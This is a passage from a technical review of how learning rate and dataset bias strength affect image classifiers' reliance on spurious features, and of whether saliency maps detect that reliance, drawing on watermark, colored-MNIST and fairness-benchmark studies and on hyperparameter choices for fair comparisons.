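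The condition comes from an idealized theory of very wide networks and applies only to early training. It doesn't include the learning rate, so within this theory a higher rate would put the bias feature ahead sooner but wouldn't change which feature is ahead.

Neither study tested whether raising the learning rate, by a factor of about five at λ = 0.95, would compensate for the weaker gradient. A higher rate would also speed up the learning of the bias feature, and training might become unstable before the core feature caught up.

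Bias strength may also matter less when training starts from a pre-trained network. Qiu and colleagues used images that pair a truck or car with a handwritten 0 or 1, with the vehicle as the core feature. Networks with random starting weights relied more on the digit as the bias grew, while pre-trained networks were highly resistant to the bias.

### High learning rates on biased images

The most extensive experiments on the learning rate come from Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained networks on biased data at a range of learning rates and tested them on data where the bias feature gives no information about the label. Higher rates improved accuracy on this unbiased data in nearly every setup.

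Most of the results come from four image datasets with ten classes each:

- Colored MNIST, where the network has to recognize a digit and the digit's colour is the bias feature.
- Double MNIST, where the label is the left of two digits and the brighter right digit is the bias feature.
- MNIST-CIFAR, where a handwritten digit accompanies a photograph of the object to be recognized.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the type of image distortion goes with the object.

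There were also two artificial tasks and two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the background goes with the kind of bird.

The models included a fully connected network, a convolutional network, ResNet18, ResNet50 and a larger ResNet. Barsbey and colleagues trained most of them at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until they classified every training example correctly. The researchers tried higher rates until at least one seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, and generally averaged the results over three or more seeds.

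For ResNet18, the supplement to Barsbey and colleagues' paper gives these ranges:

| Dataset | Training examples that contradict the bias | Learning rates | Lowest and highest unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3%, 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4%, 95.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 10% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2%, 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2%, 47.8% |

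These are the lowest and highest accuracies across all the learning rates tested, so they don't necessarily come from the lowest and highest rates. Because accuracy tended to rise with the learning rate, the best rates were probably near the upper end of the stable range. If that holds at every bias strength, the best rate would change with the stability limit, which falls only slightly as the bias grows in the two-feature model.

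The effect of the learning rate also depends on the network. On Double MNIST, ResNet50's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%, while on Colored MNIST, the fully connected network's accuracy stayed between 72.7% and 76.1%. A Swin Transformer, a pre-trained image network, improved its accuracy on the worst-classified group of CelebA images from 40.9% to 48.2%. It was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, at learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, so a "high" rate would be quite different for another optimizer.

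Unfinished training doesn't explain these results. When Barsbey and colleagues trained the networks further, until the loss fell below 0.00001, accuracy on unbiased data hardly changed at low or high learning rates. In the two-feature model, though, extra steps would have closed the gap.

Settings other than the learning rate also help. On Colored MNIST, the best ResNet18 in the learning-rate comparison reached 92.2%. The best result was 91.2% when only the momentum changed and 90.3% when only the batch size changed. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on squared weights gave 94.3%. The best learning rate may therefore depend as much on the rest of the setup as on the bias.

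### What happened to the saliency maps

Barsbey and colleagues also computed Integrated Gradients maps. These are most useful on Double MNIST, because its core and bias digits occupy different parts of the image. The share of the map on the core digit generally rose with the learning rate, following the same pattern as a separate measure of how selectively the network's units respond to the correct class.

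Barsbey and colleagues also present example maps for ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At low learning rates, the maps emphasize backgrounds, colours and textures, and at high rates they emphasize the outlines of objects. Part of this difference may come from the choice of images. They chose images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks classified correctly and fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks did, so the low-rate maps mostly explain incorrect predictions.

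They also used a program that separates objects from backgrounds to measure how much of each saliency map fell on the background. This share was lower at high learning rates too. That is better evidence than the examples, but ordinary photographs have no known bias feature, so a network that uses the sea to identify a ship may be relying on a harmful shortcut or on sensible context.

### Confident mistakes

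Barsbey and colleagues propose that high learning rates help by making the network more confident in its mistakes. Early in training, a network often relies on the easier bias feature and misclassifies the examples that contradict it. A high learning rate makes the weights and logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these wrong predictions, which the usual classification loss penalizes heavily.

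With two classes, let m be the logit of the class that the bias feature indicates minus the other logit. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for an example that follows the bias and ln(1 + eᵐ) for one that contradicts it. If 2.5% of the examples contradict the bias, they account for about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and about 95% at m = 5. At m = 5, the network trains almost as if the dataset contained only these examples.

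This fits the calculation by Qiu and colleagues. A network that has learned only the bias feature can settle at a confidence level where the examples that follow the bias and those that contradict it contribute equal and opposite gradients to the bias weights. If a high learning rate carries the network past that level, the contradicting examples contribute the larger gradient, and training moves the network away from the bias feature.

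The peak share of the loss that came from these examples during training correlated strongly with the network's final accuracy on unbiased data. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate could affect both separately. Focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight, provides a partial check. On Colored MNIST it did about as well as a high learning rate, reaching up to 91.8% accuracy. On MNIST-CIFAR it reached only 40.4%, compared with 47.5% for a high learning rate, so something else may be involved there.

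If the explanation is right, the best learning rate should depend on the strength of the bias. Examples that contradict the bias make up half of the loss at m ≈ 0.8 when they are 25% of the dataset, but only at m ≈ 2.6 when they are 2.5%. Networks might therefore need a higher learning rate to overcome a stronger bias. This is an inference, and it could fail if the bias is so strong that most batches contain no contradicting examples.

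The timing of the high learning rate also matters. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 started at a rate of 0.1 and later switched to 0.001. It kept almost all the benefit of the high rate if the switch came after 1,000 steps. The starting rate may therefore matter more than the later one for developers who lower the rate during training.

### Which bias strengths have researchers compared?

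None of these studies reports the best learning rate at each of several bias strengths. Barsbey and colleagues tested a wide range of learning rates but usually kept the bias fixed within a dataset. Comparing Colored MNIST with Corrupted CIFAR-10 doesn't isolate the effect of bias strength, because the images and task difficulty also differ.

The one exception is the fully connected networks, which did poorly with 10% contradicting examples and so were trained with 25% on MNIST-CIFAR and Corrupted CIFAR-10. On MNIST-CIFAR, their accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over the learning rates tested, compared with 21 points for ResNet18. The weaker bias could explain the difference, but so could the different architecture or the much narrower range of rates, 0.001 to 0.01.

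Qiu and colleagues did the reverse. They varied the bias strength but did not look for the best learning rate at each level.

Shrestha and colleagues come closest to studying learning rate and bias strength together. Their Biased MNIST dataset places a digit in a grid of nine cells and has seven bias features, including colour, position and texture. Each feature has a fixed probability, normally 70%, of taking the value associated with the digit. At 70%, they tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 with several strengths of weight decay. For almost every method, 0.001 gave the highest accuracy on unbiased data.

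The best learning rate could be above 0.001, since that was the highest rate tried. The search also used only one seed. Shrestha and colleagues did test other bias strengths, and the accuracy of every method fell as the probability rose from 50% to 90%, but they don't report the best rate for each strength.

Their results on CelebA show that the best learning rate can depend on how the developer deals with the bias. The best rate was 0.001 with standard training, but 0.00001, combined with strong weight decay, for two methods that give rare groups more weight. On Biased MNIST, the same two methods worked best at 0.001, so low rates aren't best for these methods on every dataset.

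Researchers have found that high learning rates can reduce reliance on a bias feature and that strong biases can slow the learning of core features. They can only infer from these two findings, and from simple models, that the best rate changes with bias strength. Testing this would require training networks at every combination of several rates and bias strengths, with enough seeds to tell the best rates apart. The rates would also have to go high enough that the best one isn't the highest tested.

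### Tuning each condition separately

Researchers commonly tune the learning rate separately for each network to make comparisons fair. If the best rate changes with the strength of the dataset bias, and they do this when comparing saliency maps across bias strengths, the networks will differ in learning rate as well as in bias strength.

In the two-feature model, tuning the learning rate separately for each bias strength can hide the bias's effect on the map. After 50 steps at η = 0.1, the bias feature's share of the map is 4% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 0.9. If the researcher raises η to 0.5 for the stronger bias, its share also falls to 4%, and the bias seems to have no effect on the map.

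Tuning the learning rate can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose the researcher picks the rate with the lowest error on biased data after one step, then trains for ten steps. That rate is 0.71 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.53 at ρ = 0.9, and the bias feature's share is 0.6% and 29%, respectively. If both models had trained at 0.71, the share at ρ = 0.9 would have been 24%, so about 5 of the 28 percentage points between the two maps come from the learning rate.

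The right comparison depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what maps developers will see in practice may want to include the effect of tuning, because developers tune. To find out what the bias does to a network under the same training procedure, the researcher has to separate the effect of the bias from that of the learning rate.

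## Does a changed map mean that the model uses different features?

A changed map does not necessarily mean that the model uses different features, because a map can also change when the predictions do not. Researchers can check whether the model's use of features has changed by planting known features and comparing the map with a separate measurement of how much the model relies on them.

### Planting a feature

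To measure how much a network relies on a planted watermark, a researcher can compare its predictions on the same pictures with and without the watermark. If the average probability of "dog" rises from 0.10 to 0.60 when the watermark is added, the network relies on it heavily, whereas a rise to only 0.11 means it hardly does. The researcher then computes saliency maps for the watermarked pictures and checks how much importance falls on the watermark.

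Removing a feature works the same way but needs more care, because the replacement can also affect the prediction. For example, if a black box covers a watermark in the corner of an image, the network may respond to the box as well as to the loss of the watermark.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure how much a network relies on a planted signal in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take images that lack the signal and that the network doesn't assign to the class associated with it. They then add the signal and measure the share of images that switch to that class. They classify a network as relying on the signal if the share is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10% for every class and every planted signal. These are extreme cases. A change of learning rate might move a network from 40% to 60%, which would be harder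 to see in a map.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues tested whether saliency maps highlight a watermark because the network has learned to use it. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, a translucent logo, so the correlation between watermark and label is 0.6. In the balanced version, half of each class has it, and in the third version no picture does. They split each version in five ways and trained five networks with different starting weights on each split, for a total of 25 networks per version.

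They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They computed saliency maps for every test picture with and without the watermark, ignoring the sign of the scores, and divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of all pixels. A ratio of 1 means that the watermarked area is only as important as the average for the picture.

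The ratios in this table are for Integrated Gradients, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Training pictures | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks | Ratio, watermark present | Ratio, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.38 | 1.19 |

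The networks trained on confounded pictures clearly use the watermark, because their AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark is no longer correlated with the label. The balanced networks do equally well on all three test sets. Yet the two groups' maps highlight the watermark almost equally, with ratios of 1.85 and 1.68. The networks trained without any watermarks have the highest ratio, 2.38.

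A missing watermark is also informative in the confounded version because it suggests a cat, but the maps barely reflect this. The ratio for the empty area is 1.11 in the confounded networks and slightly higher in the networks trained without watermarks.

### How much of the variation comes from training?

Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains:

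| Method | Watermark in the test picture | Training setting, all three | Training setting, confounded and balanced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 54% | 15% | 3% |

Deconvolution is a close relative of Guided Backpropagation, Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP scores with gradients, and the αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately.

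The percentages come from linear mixed models. Such a model predicts a number from fixed effects, which are the same for all the data, and from random effects, which allow for measurements that belong together, such as several ratios for one picture. Clark and colleagues fitted one model with the watermark's presence as the fixed effect and another with the training setting. Leaving out any random effects, the model for the watermark is

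ratio = b₀ + b₁ · (1 if the watermark is present, 0 if not) + remainder

and the percentage is R², the share of the variance in the ratio that the model explains.

For Integrated Gradients, simple arithmetic gives the same shares. The average ratio is 1.97 with the watermark and 1.11 without it. Each average is 0.43 from the midpoint, so the watermark accounts for a variance of about 0.18. The total variance, calculated from the published means and standard errors, is about 0.285, so the watermark's share is 64%. The averages for the three training settings are 1.48, 1.36 and 1.78. Their variance is about 0.03, or 11% of the total.

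But this calculation understates how much the training setting matters. Half the pictures have no watermark, so there is little for their maps to highlight in that area, and the large gap between the two kinds of picture inflates the total variance. Using only watermarked pictures raises the setting's share of the variance from 11% to about half for Integrated Gradients. When only the confounded and balanced networks are compared, the same restriction raises the share from 2–3% to roughly 10–20%, depending on the method.

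So the training data affect how strongly a map highlights a watermark. But most of this effect comes from the networks that had never seen watermarks, which doesn't help a developer looking for learned biases.

The shares also provide little information about a single network's map, because Clark and colleagues averaged each picture's ratio over five networks from one data split before fitting the models. This averaging removes much of the seed noise. They computed the p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁶, with the 1,440 test pictures as the sample. The p-values show that these networks differ, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks trained the same way, because each setting had only five networks.

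### Why maps highlight an uninformative watermark

Clark and colleagues attribute the high ratios mainly to salience, because the watermark is bright and has sharp edges. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.69 for watermarked pictures and 1.06 for the others, almost the same as Integrated Gradients gave for the balanced networks.

To separate brightness from edges, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, where 0 is the brightest value and 1 is the darkest. The networks classified about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark.

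One possible reason for the reversal is the baseline in Integrated Gradients, since a pixel's score depends on its distance from the baseline. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the usual encoding and a white image in the inverted one, so the light watermark is far from the baseline in the first and close to it in the second. The saliency map therefore partly reflects the choice of baseline.

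A network can also use the watermark's pixels without the watermark affecting its predictions. Suppose pixel x₁ shows part of the animal with the watermark on top, and pixel x₂ shows only the watermark. The network can recover the animal's brightness by computing f(x) = x₁ − x₂. If the animal contributes 1 and the watermark adds 1 to both pixels, the input is (2, 1) with the watermark and (1, 0) without it. The output is 1 both times, so the network's reliance on the watermark is zero. But Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (2, −1) for the watermarked picture, so x₂ still gets a substantial score.

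Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, because it removes unwanted variation from another feature. The map's score for the pixel is accurate, since changing x₂ alone would change the output, but it doesn't mean that the watermark is evidence for a cat or a dog. The balanced networks could be doing something similar, but suppression can't explain why networks that never saw a watermark have an even higher ratio.

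Those networks may respond to the watermark. Their AUROC is 0.90 without watermarks, 0.87 when half of each class has one, and 0.85 when mostly dogs do. The drop from 0.87 to 0.85 suggests that the watermark shifts their predictions toward cat, because a shift toward dog should have raised the AUROC. Part of their high ratio could then reflect a real influence on the predictions.

The AUROC can't answer this question, because it measures only how one group of pictures ranks against another. A watermark that raised every picture's "dog" score by the same amount would leave the AUROC on an all-watermarked test set unchanged. The average change in the "dog" score when the watermark is added to a picture would be a better measure. Clark and colleagues ran their networks on both versions of each picture, but report reliance only as AUROC.

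A second experiment, with a stronger bias, produced a similar mismatch. Networks had to tell animals from vehicles, and the confounded training data had half the animals darkened and half the vehicles brightened. The AUROC of networks trained on this data dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. For every method except Deconvolution, the importance of the lightness values still depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, whichever data the network was trained on. The difference in importance between dark and bright pictures was somewhat larger for the confounded networks, so the maps did weakly reflect what those networks had learned.

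### Can maps reveal a bias that nobody suspects?

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can test for that directly. Saliency maps would be more useful if they could also reveal biases nobody suspected, but researchers disagree about whether they can.

Adebayo and colleagues found that they mostly can't. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and trained five networks of each kind. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. For the hand X-rays, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave these results:

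| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Biased and normal networks' maps of images without the signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Biased and normal networks' maps of images with the signal | 0.51–0.55 | 0.47–0.49 |

The maps located the tag fairly well in networks that relied on it, but they did not locate the blur well in networks that relied on the blur. The maps of normal networks also falsely highlighted the tag, much as the balanced networks' maps highlighted the watermark.

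The middle row covers a developer who doesn't know about the signal and checks only images without it. If a biased network's maps look normal for these images, the developer has no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps are not a reliable warning, but the numbers alone aren't enough to establish this. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the maps did differ. Judging how much the bias contributed also requires the similarity between maps from two normal networks that differ only in their seed. If that is also about 0.37, the bias added no visible difference, and if it is 0.8, the bias changed the maps a great deal.

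Their user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps of a biased network gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about possible biases. Without explanations, the median was 4. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but they didn't lead them to reject the network. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and who used a different method, which tests whether a network responds to a concept the user names.

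Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, instead tested whether maps contain information about a bias even if people can't see it. They trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased networks to recognize simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the planted signal. They then trained a separate classifier on the maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested how well it could identify, from a single map, whether one of the remaining 60 networks was biased. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 0.5.

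For Integrated Gradients, the score was 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset of shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on another. On the second dataset, the classifier was almost always right, even for images that lacked the signal and came from classes never paired with it. A person looking at those maps would see nothing suspicious.

This resembles the consistency test by Watson and colleagues, in which a classifier had to tell two trained models apart and could use any peculiarity of either one to do so. Here the classifier has to recognize networks it wasn't trained on, so it needs a pattern that biased networks share across seeds.

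Cardozo and colleagues also showed a weakness in the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which always highlight what the network uses, and random heatmaps made of noise. For images without the signal, the similarity between the maps of biased and unbiased networks was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the random ones. The measure hardly distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one, whereas the classifier scored 0.82 on the ideal heatmaps and 0.51 on the random ones.

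The two studies are compatible, because maps can differ systematically between biased and unbiased networks without people noticing. But the classifier needed examples from 140 networks whose bias was already known, so it wouldn't help a developer who has one network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it. A high score also doesn't mean that the maps point to the bias. Networks that can use an easy shortcut may become confident sooner or learn less about the shapes, which could change their maps everywhere. That would fit the near-perfect accuracy on unrelated images, although Cardozo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

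A newer method better isolates a planted signal once someone has found it. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) describe each image as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as short pen strokes, and assign importance to the patterns instead of the pixels. They put a watermark on every handwritten 6 in the training data, removed the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark, and retrained the network. On test images where the watermark was no longer associated with the digit 6, its accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean data.

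The change in the predictions confirms, without relying on another map, that the removed patterns were the right ones. But the program received the watermark's exact location, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find an unknown bias. The accuracy is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best result over many choices of how many patterns to remove.

### Comparing the map with reliance

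When two networks differ in a training setting, a researcher can measure both how much their reliance on a planted feature differs and how much the importance on that feature differs. In this table, "changed" means changed by more than networks that differ only in their seed:

| | Map changed | Map did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance changed** | The model uses the feature differently, and the method picked this up, provided both changed in the same direction. | The model uses the feature differently, but the method missed it. |
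| **Reliance did not change** | The map doesn't show a change in reliance. The method may be responding to something irrelevant to the predictions, or the model may use the same pixels in another way. | There is no sign of a change in either. The model may still use other features differently. |

Even when a network's reliance on a feature and its saliency map both change, they can change in opposite directions. For example, a higher learning rate might halve a network's reliance on the watermark while increasing the watermark's share of the map. Someone comparing the maps could then wrongly conclude that the network relies on the watermark more.

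The comparison between the confounded and balanced networks nearly fits the upper right cell, because their reliance on the watermark differs clearly but their maps differ only a little. The comparison between the balanced networks and those trained without watermarks is harder to place. Their maps differ a lot, but without the change in score for each picture, it isn't clear how much their reliance on the watermark differs.

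A method that fails the parameter randomization test would usually end up in the right-hand column, but one that passes can end up in any cell.

### When the learning rate matters as much as the data

Clark and colleagues report the same learning rate, 0.005, for all three training settings, so a difference in learning rate can't explain why the confounded and balanced networks have different maps. They also kept the batch size, momentum and weight decay the same throughout the watermark experiment. They give no reason for choosing 0.005 and don't mention any tuning.

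This result holds only for that learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates usually make networks rely less on a bias feature. At a higher rate, the confounded networks might have used the watermark less, and the gap between their maps and those of the balanced networks might have been even smaller.

Training length may also have differed. Clark and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs but kept the version from the epoch with the highest AUROC on validation pictures. Those pictures followed the same watermark pattern as the training pictures, so the best epoch could come earlier when the watermark is informative. Using the same learning rate for every network therefore doesn't guarantee equal amounts of training, because stopping sooner has much the same effect in the two-feature model as lowering the learning rate.

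Tuning the learning rate separately for each setting would have been riskier, as in the two-feature model. With Integrated Gradients, the ratio for watermarked pictures differs by only 0.17 between the confounded and balanced networks, so a learning-rate effect of that size could cancel the difference or double it. The study doesn't show whether the learning rate has an effect that large.

Adebayo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size of their smaller network on validation data. They don't say whether they tuned them separately for normal and biased networks. If they did, some of the difference between the two groups' maps could come from the tuning.

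The same problem would affect a classifier like the one Cardozo and colleagues trained. If all the biased networks had one learning rate and all the unbiased ones another, the classifier could score 100% by detecting the learning rate, even if the bias had no effect on the maps.

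## Which settings should be held fixed when explanations are compared?

Which settings to hold fixed depends on what the comparison is for. Suppose a researcher trains one group of classifiers on weakly biased data and another on strongly biased data, to compare their saliency maps. If both groups use the same hyperparameters, their accuracy may differ. If the researcher adjusts the hyperparameters until the accuracies match, the groups differ in how they were trained as well as in their data. It usually isn't possible to keep both hyperparameters and accuracy equal, so the researcher has to decide which difference to accept.

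Four designs are in use:

| Design | Question | What can differ between conditions besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared settings: the same hyperparameters in every condition | What do the data do to the maps under this training procedure? | Accuracy, and how far training has progressed |
| Separate tuning: the best hyperparameters for each condition | What maps will developers see after tuning their models? | Hyperparameters |
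| Matched performance: hyperparameters chosen so that models do equally well | Do the maps differ between equally good models? | Hyperparameters |
| Shared range: the same spread of hyperparameters in every condition | Does the difference hold across many settings? | Accuracy, as with shared settings |

In all four cases, the test images, the settings of the saliency method and any later processing of the maps should stay the same. For example, Karimi and colleagues processed the maps from every network in the same way, clipping the largest 1% of values in each map, rescaling the map to a common range and setting negative scores to zero.

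### One comparison, several answers

The linear model with a core feature x₁ and a bias feature x₂ shows how much the design matters. Suppose the researcher trains it for 50 steps at ρ = 0.5 and at ρ = 0.9, and compares the bias feature's share of the gradient map:

| Design | Learning rate, ρ = 0.5 | Learning rate, ρ = 0.9 | Share, ρ = 0.5 | Share, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared settings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8% | 30% |
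| Equal error on data like the training set | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Equal error on data with uncorrelated features | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Separate tuning for the lowest error | near 1 | near 1 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| Shared range, average share | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 3.5% | 19% |

With a shared learning rate of 0.1, the stronger bias adds 26 percentage points to the bias feature's share. This is the correct measure of the bias's effect on a model trained for 50 steps at that rate. The difference would disappear with enough further steps, but the bias causes the slower training, so there's no reason to exclude that effect unless the question is about models that have finished training.

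At ρ = 0.5, this model has a squared error of 0.15% of the label variance on data like its training set. The model at ρ = 0.9 reaches the same error if its learning rate rises to about 0.35, and the difference between the maps then shrinks to about 5 points. It doesn't vanish, because using the bias feature costs the model less when the bias is strong. Once the two weights add up to 1, the squared error is

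2(1 − ρ)w₂²

so at equal error, w₂ is √(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.2 times as large at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.5.

On data with uncorrelated features, the error is 2w₂² for either model. If the two models have equal error, they therefore have equal w₂, and the difference between their maps is zero. The researcher can't learn anything about the bias from this result, because the difference would be zero however strongly the bias affected training.

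Tuning each model for the lowest error gives learning rates near 1 in both conditions, and neither map shows much of the bias feature at those rates. The bias is therefore a small concern for a developer who tunes this well, although it would have a large effect at a rate of 0.1.

### The same settings in every condition

Clark and colleagues used the same hyperparameters in their watermark experiment whether the watermark was informative, uninformative or absent. Any difference between the groups that exceeds seed noise must therefore come from the data rather than from, for example, a different learning rate.

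A difference in performance between the groups isn't always a flaw. The networks trained with an informative watermark did slightly better on pictures like their training pictures because the watermark made the task easier, so the gap is part of the data's effect. To remove it, Clark and colleagues would have had to make one group of networks worse on purpose.

A result obtained at one fixed setting may not hold at others. At a rate of 0.8, the 26-point difference in the two-feature model would have been less than one point. A fixed setting can also suit one condition better than another, particularly if the researcher tuned it on that condition and reused it for the rest.

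Research on fairness shows that comparing methods under one standard setting can be misleading. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a benchmark of seven bias-mitigation methods, which alter training so that a model treats different groups of people more alike. The benchmark had used a single standard set of hyperparameters, under which a method called HSIC appeared to give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

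Ganesh and colleagues repeated the comparison with other batch sizes, learning rates and architectures. On Adult, a dataset of census records, two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some of these settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, and two methods that had not stood out before had good fairness scores.

HSIC's results on other datasets suggest why a standard setting can favour one method. HSIC estimates statistical dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, so larger batches should help it. On two small datasets with smaller batches, it no longer clearly performed best. The benchmark's overall ranking did not show this because it combined results from many datasets, most of them large.

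The study measured the fairness of predictions, not saliency maps. But if changing the batch size can reverse the ranking of two training methods, it could plausibly change which of two conditions produces maps with a larger share on a watermark. Someone who uses shared settings should repeat the comparison at a few other learning rates, or at least choose the rate before looking at any maps.

### Separate tuning

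*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) questions whether comparisons with fixed training parameters are fair. The researchers instead searched for the best optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and method-specific settings separately for each bias-mitigation method on each dataset. This took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Tuning each condition separately prevents one from looking bad just because the standard setting didn't suit it. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best runs of each method, several methods offered competitive trade-offs on almost every dataset, and all seven did on German Credit. Developers also tune their models, so this design better reflects the models people will use.

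For saliency maps, the drawback is that the learning rate can now vary with the condition. As the two-feature model showed, this can hide or exaggerate an effect of the bias.

Tuning also introduces chance. If two learning rates give nearly the same accuracy, the choice between them may depend on which images happened to be in the validation set, yet the resulting models may have quite different saliency maps. With gene models like those of Bensmail, small chance differences in validation results could lead to a strong penalty in one condition and a weak one in the other, which would change the reported genes.

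When researchers select the best runs over many seeds, some of those runs will have done well by luck, and a method with more runs has more chances to be lucky. Every condition should therefore get the same search grid, number of runs and selection rule, and researchers should report the hyperparameters selected for each condition.

### Matched performance

A poorly trained network can make a good explanation method look bad. If a text classifier has not learned that "she" and "he" matter, we shouldn't expect its saliency map to highlight them. This is a good reason to make sure all the models perform well before comparing their explanations.

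*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to test whether retraining different parts of BERT, a pre-trained language model, changes how well saliency methods identify the relevant words. The model classified sentences by grammatical gender. The researchers wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each sentence that differed only in gendered words, so they knew which words a correct explanation should highlight. In one dataset they changed all the gendered words, and in a harder one only those that referred to the subject.

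They tuned the learning rate for each model and kept its other hyperparameters fixed. Their stated reason was that they wanted all models to reach the same accuracy threshold, which the same hyperparameters would not have achieved. They trained each final model with five seeds. Tuning and final training together took 464 runs, averaging 68 seconds each, or about nine hours in total. These are the chosen rates and the resulting accuracies:

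| What the researchers trained | Learning rate | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: classification layer | 0.01 | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT: classification layer and new word embeddings | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT: classification layer and existing word embeddings | 0.01 | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT: classification, embedding and attention layers | 0.000005 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
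| A small attention model, from scratch | 0.01 | 99.5% | 85.1% |

(Word embeddings are the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words.)

Wilming and colleagues describe the accuracies as equivalent. This is reasonable on the easier dataset, although the first model still makes about six times as many errors as the second. On the harder dataset, the accuracies range from 85.1% to 98.8%. All are above the threshold of about 80%, but the threshold only sets a minimum. The small attention model's accuracy also had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across seeds, which suggests that some of its runs did much worse than others. Matching average accuracy would not correct for this, because each map comes from a single run.

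The learning rates differ by a factor of up to 2,000, so the rate could explain part of the result in some comparisons. On the easier dataset, explanations were better for the two BERT models with trained embeddings than for the model that also had trained attention layers. That difference could come from the attention layers, the much lower learning rate, or both.

Another comparison happens to avoid this problem, because the model with only a trained classification layer and the model with fine-tuned embeddings both used a learning rate of 0.01, the same batch size and the same number of epochs. The model with fine-tuned embeddings had better explanations on the easier dataset. So the main finding, that training the embeddings improves explanations, doesn't depend on a difference in learning rate.

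Equally accurate models can have different explanations, so a difference between two matched groups may also come from the hyperparameters that the researcher adjusted to match them.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* argues against matching models on test accuracy when comparing learning rates, because the learning rate itself affects how well a network generalizes. If a higher rate makes the maps steadier partly by improving generalization, a comparison at equal test accuracy leaves out that part of the effect. The study instead stopped every run at the same training loss, which evens out training progress without removing differences in generalization.

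### A shared range of settings

Instead of choosing one learning rate, a researcher can train models at many rates and use the same ones in every condition. The hyperparameters then vary, but they don't vary with the condition. In the two-feature model, the shares after 50 steps are:

| Learning rate | Bias feature's share, ρ = 0.5 | Bias feature's share, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.4% | 38.8% |
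| 0.1 | 3.8% | 30.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 18.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
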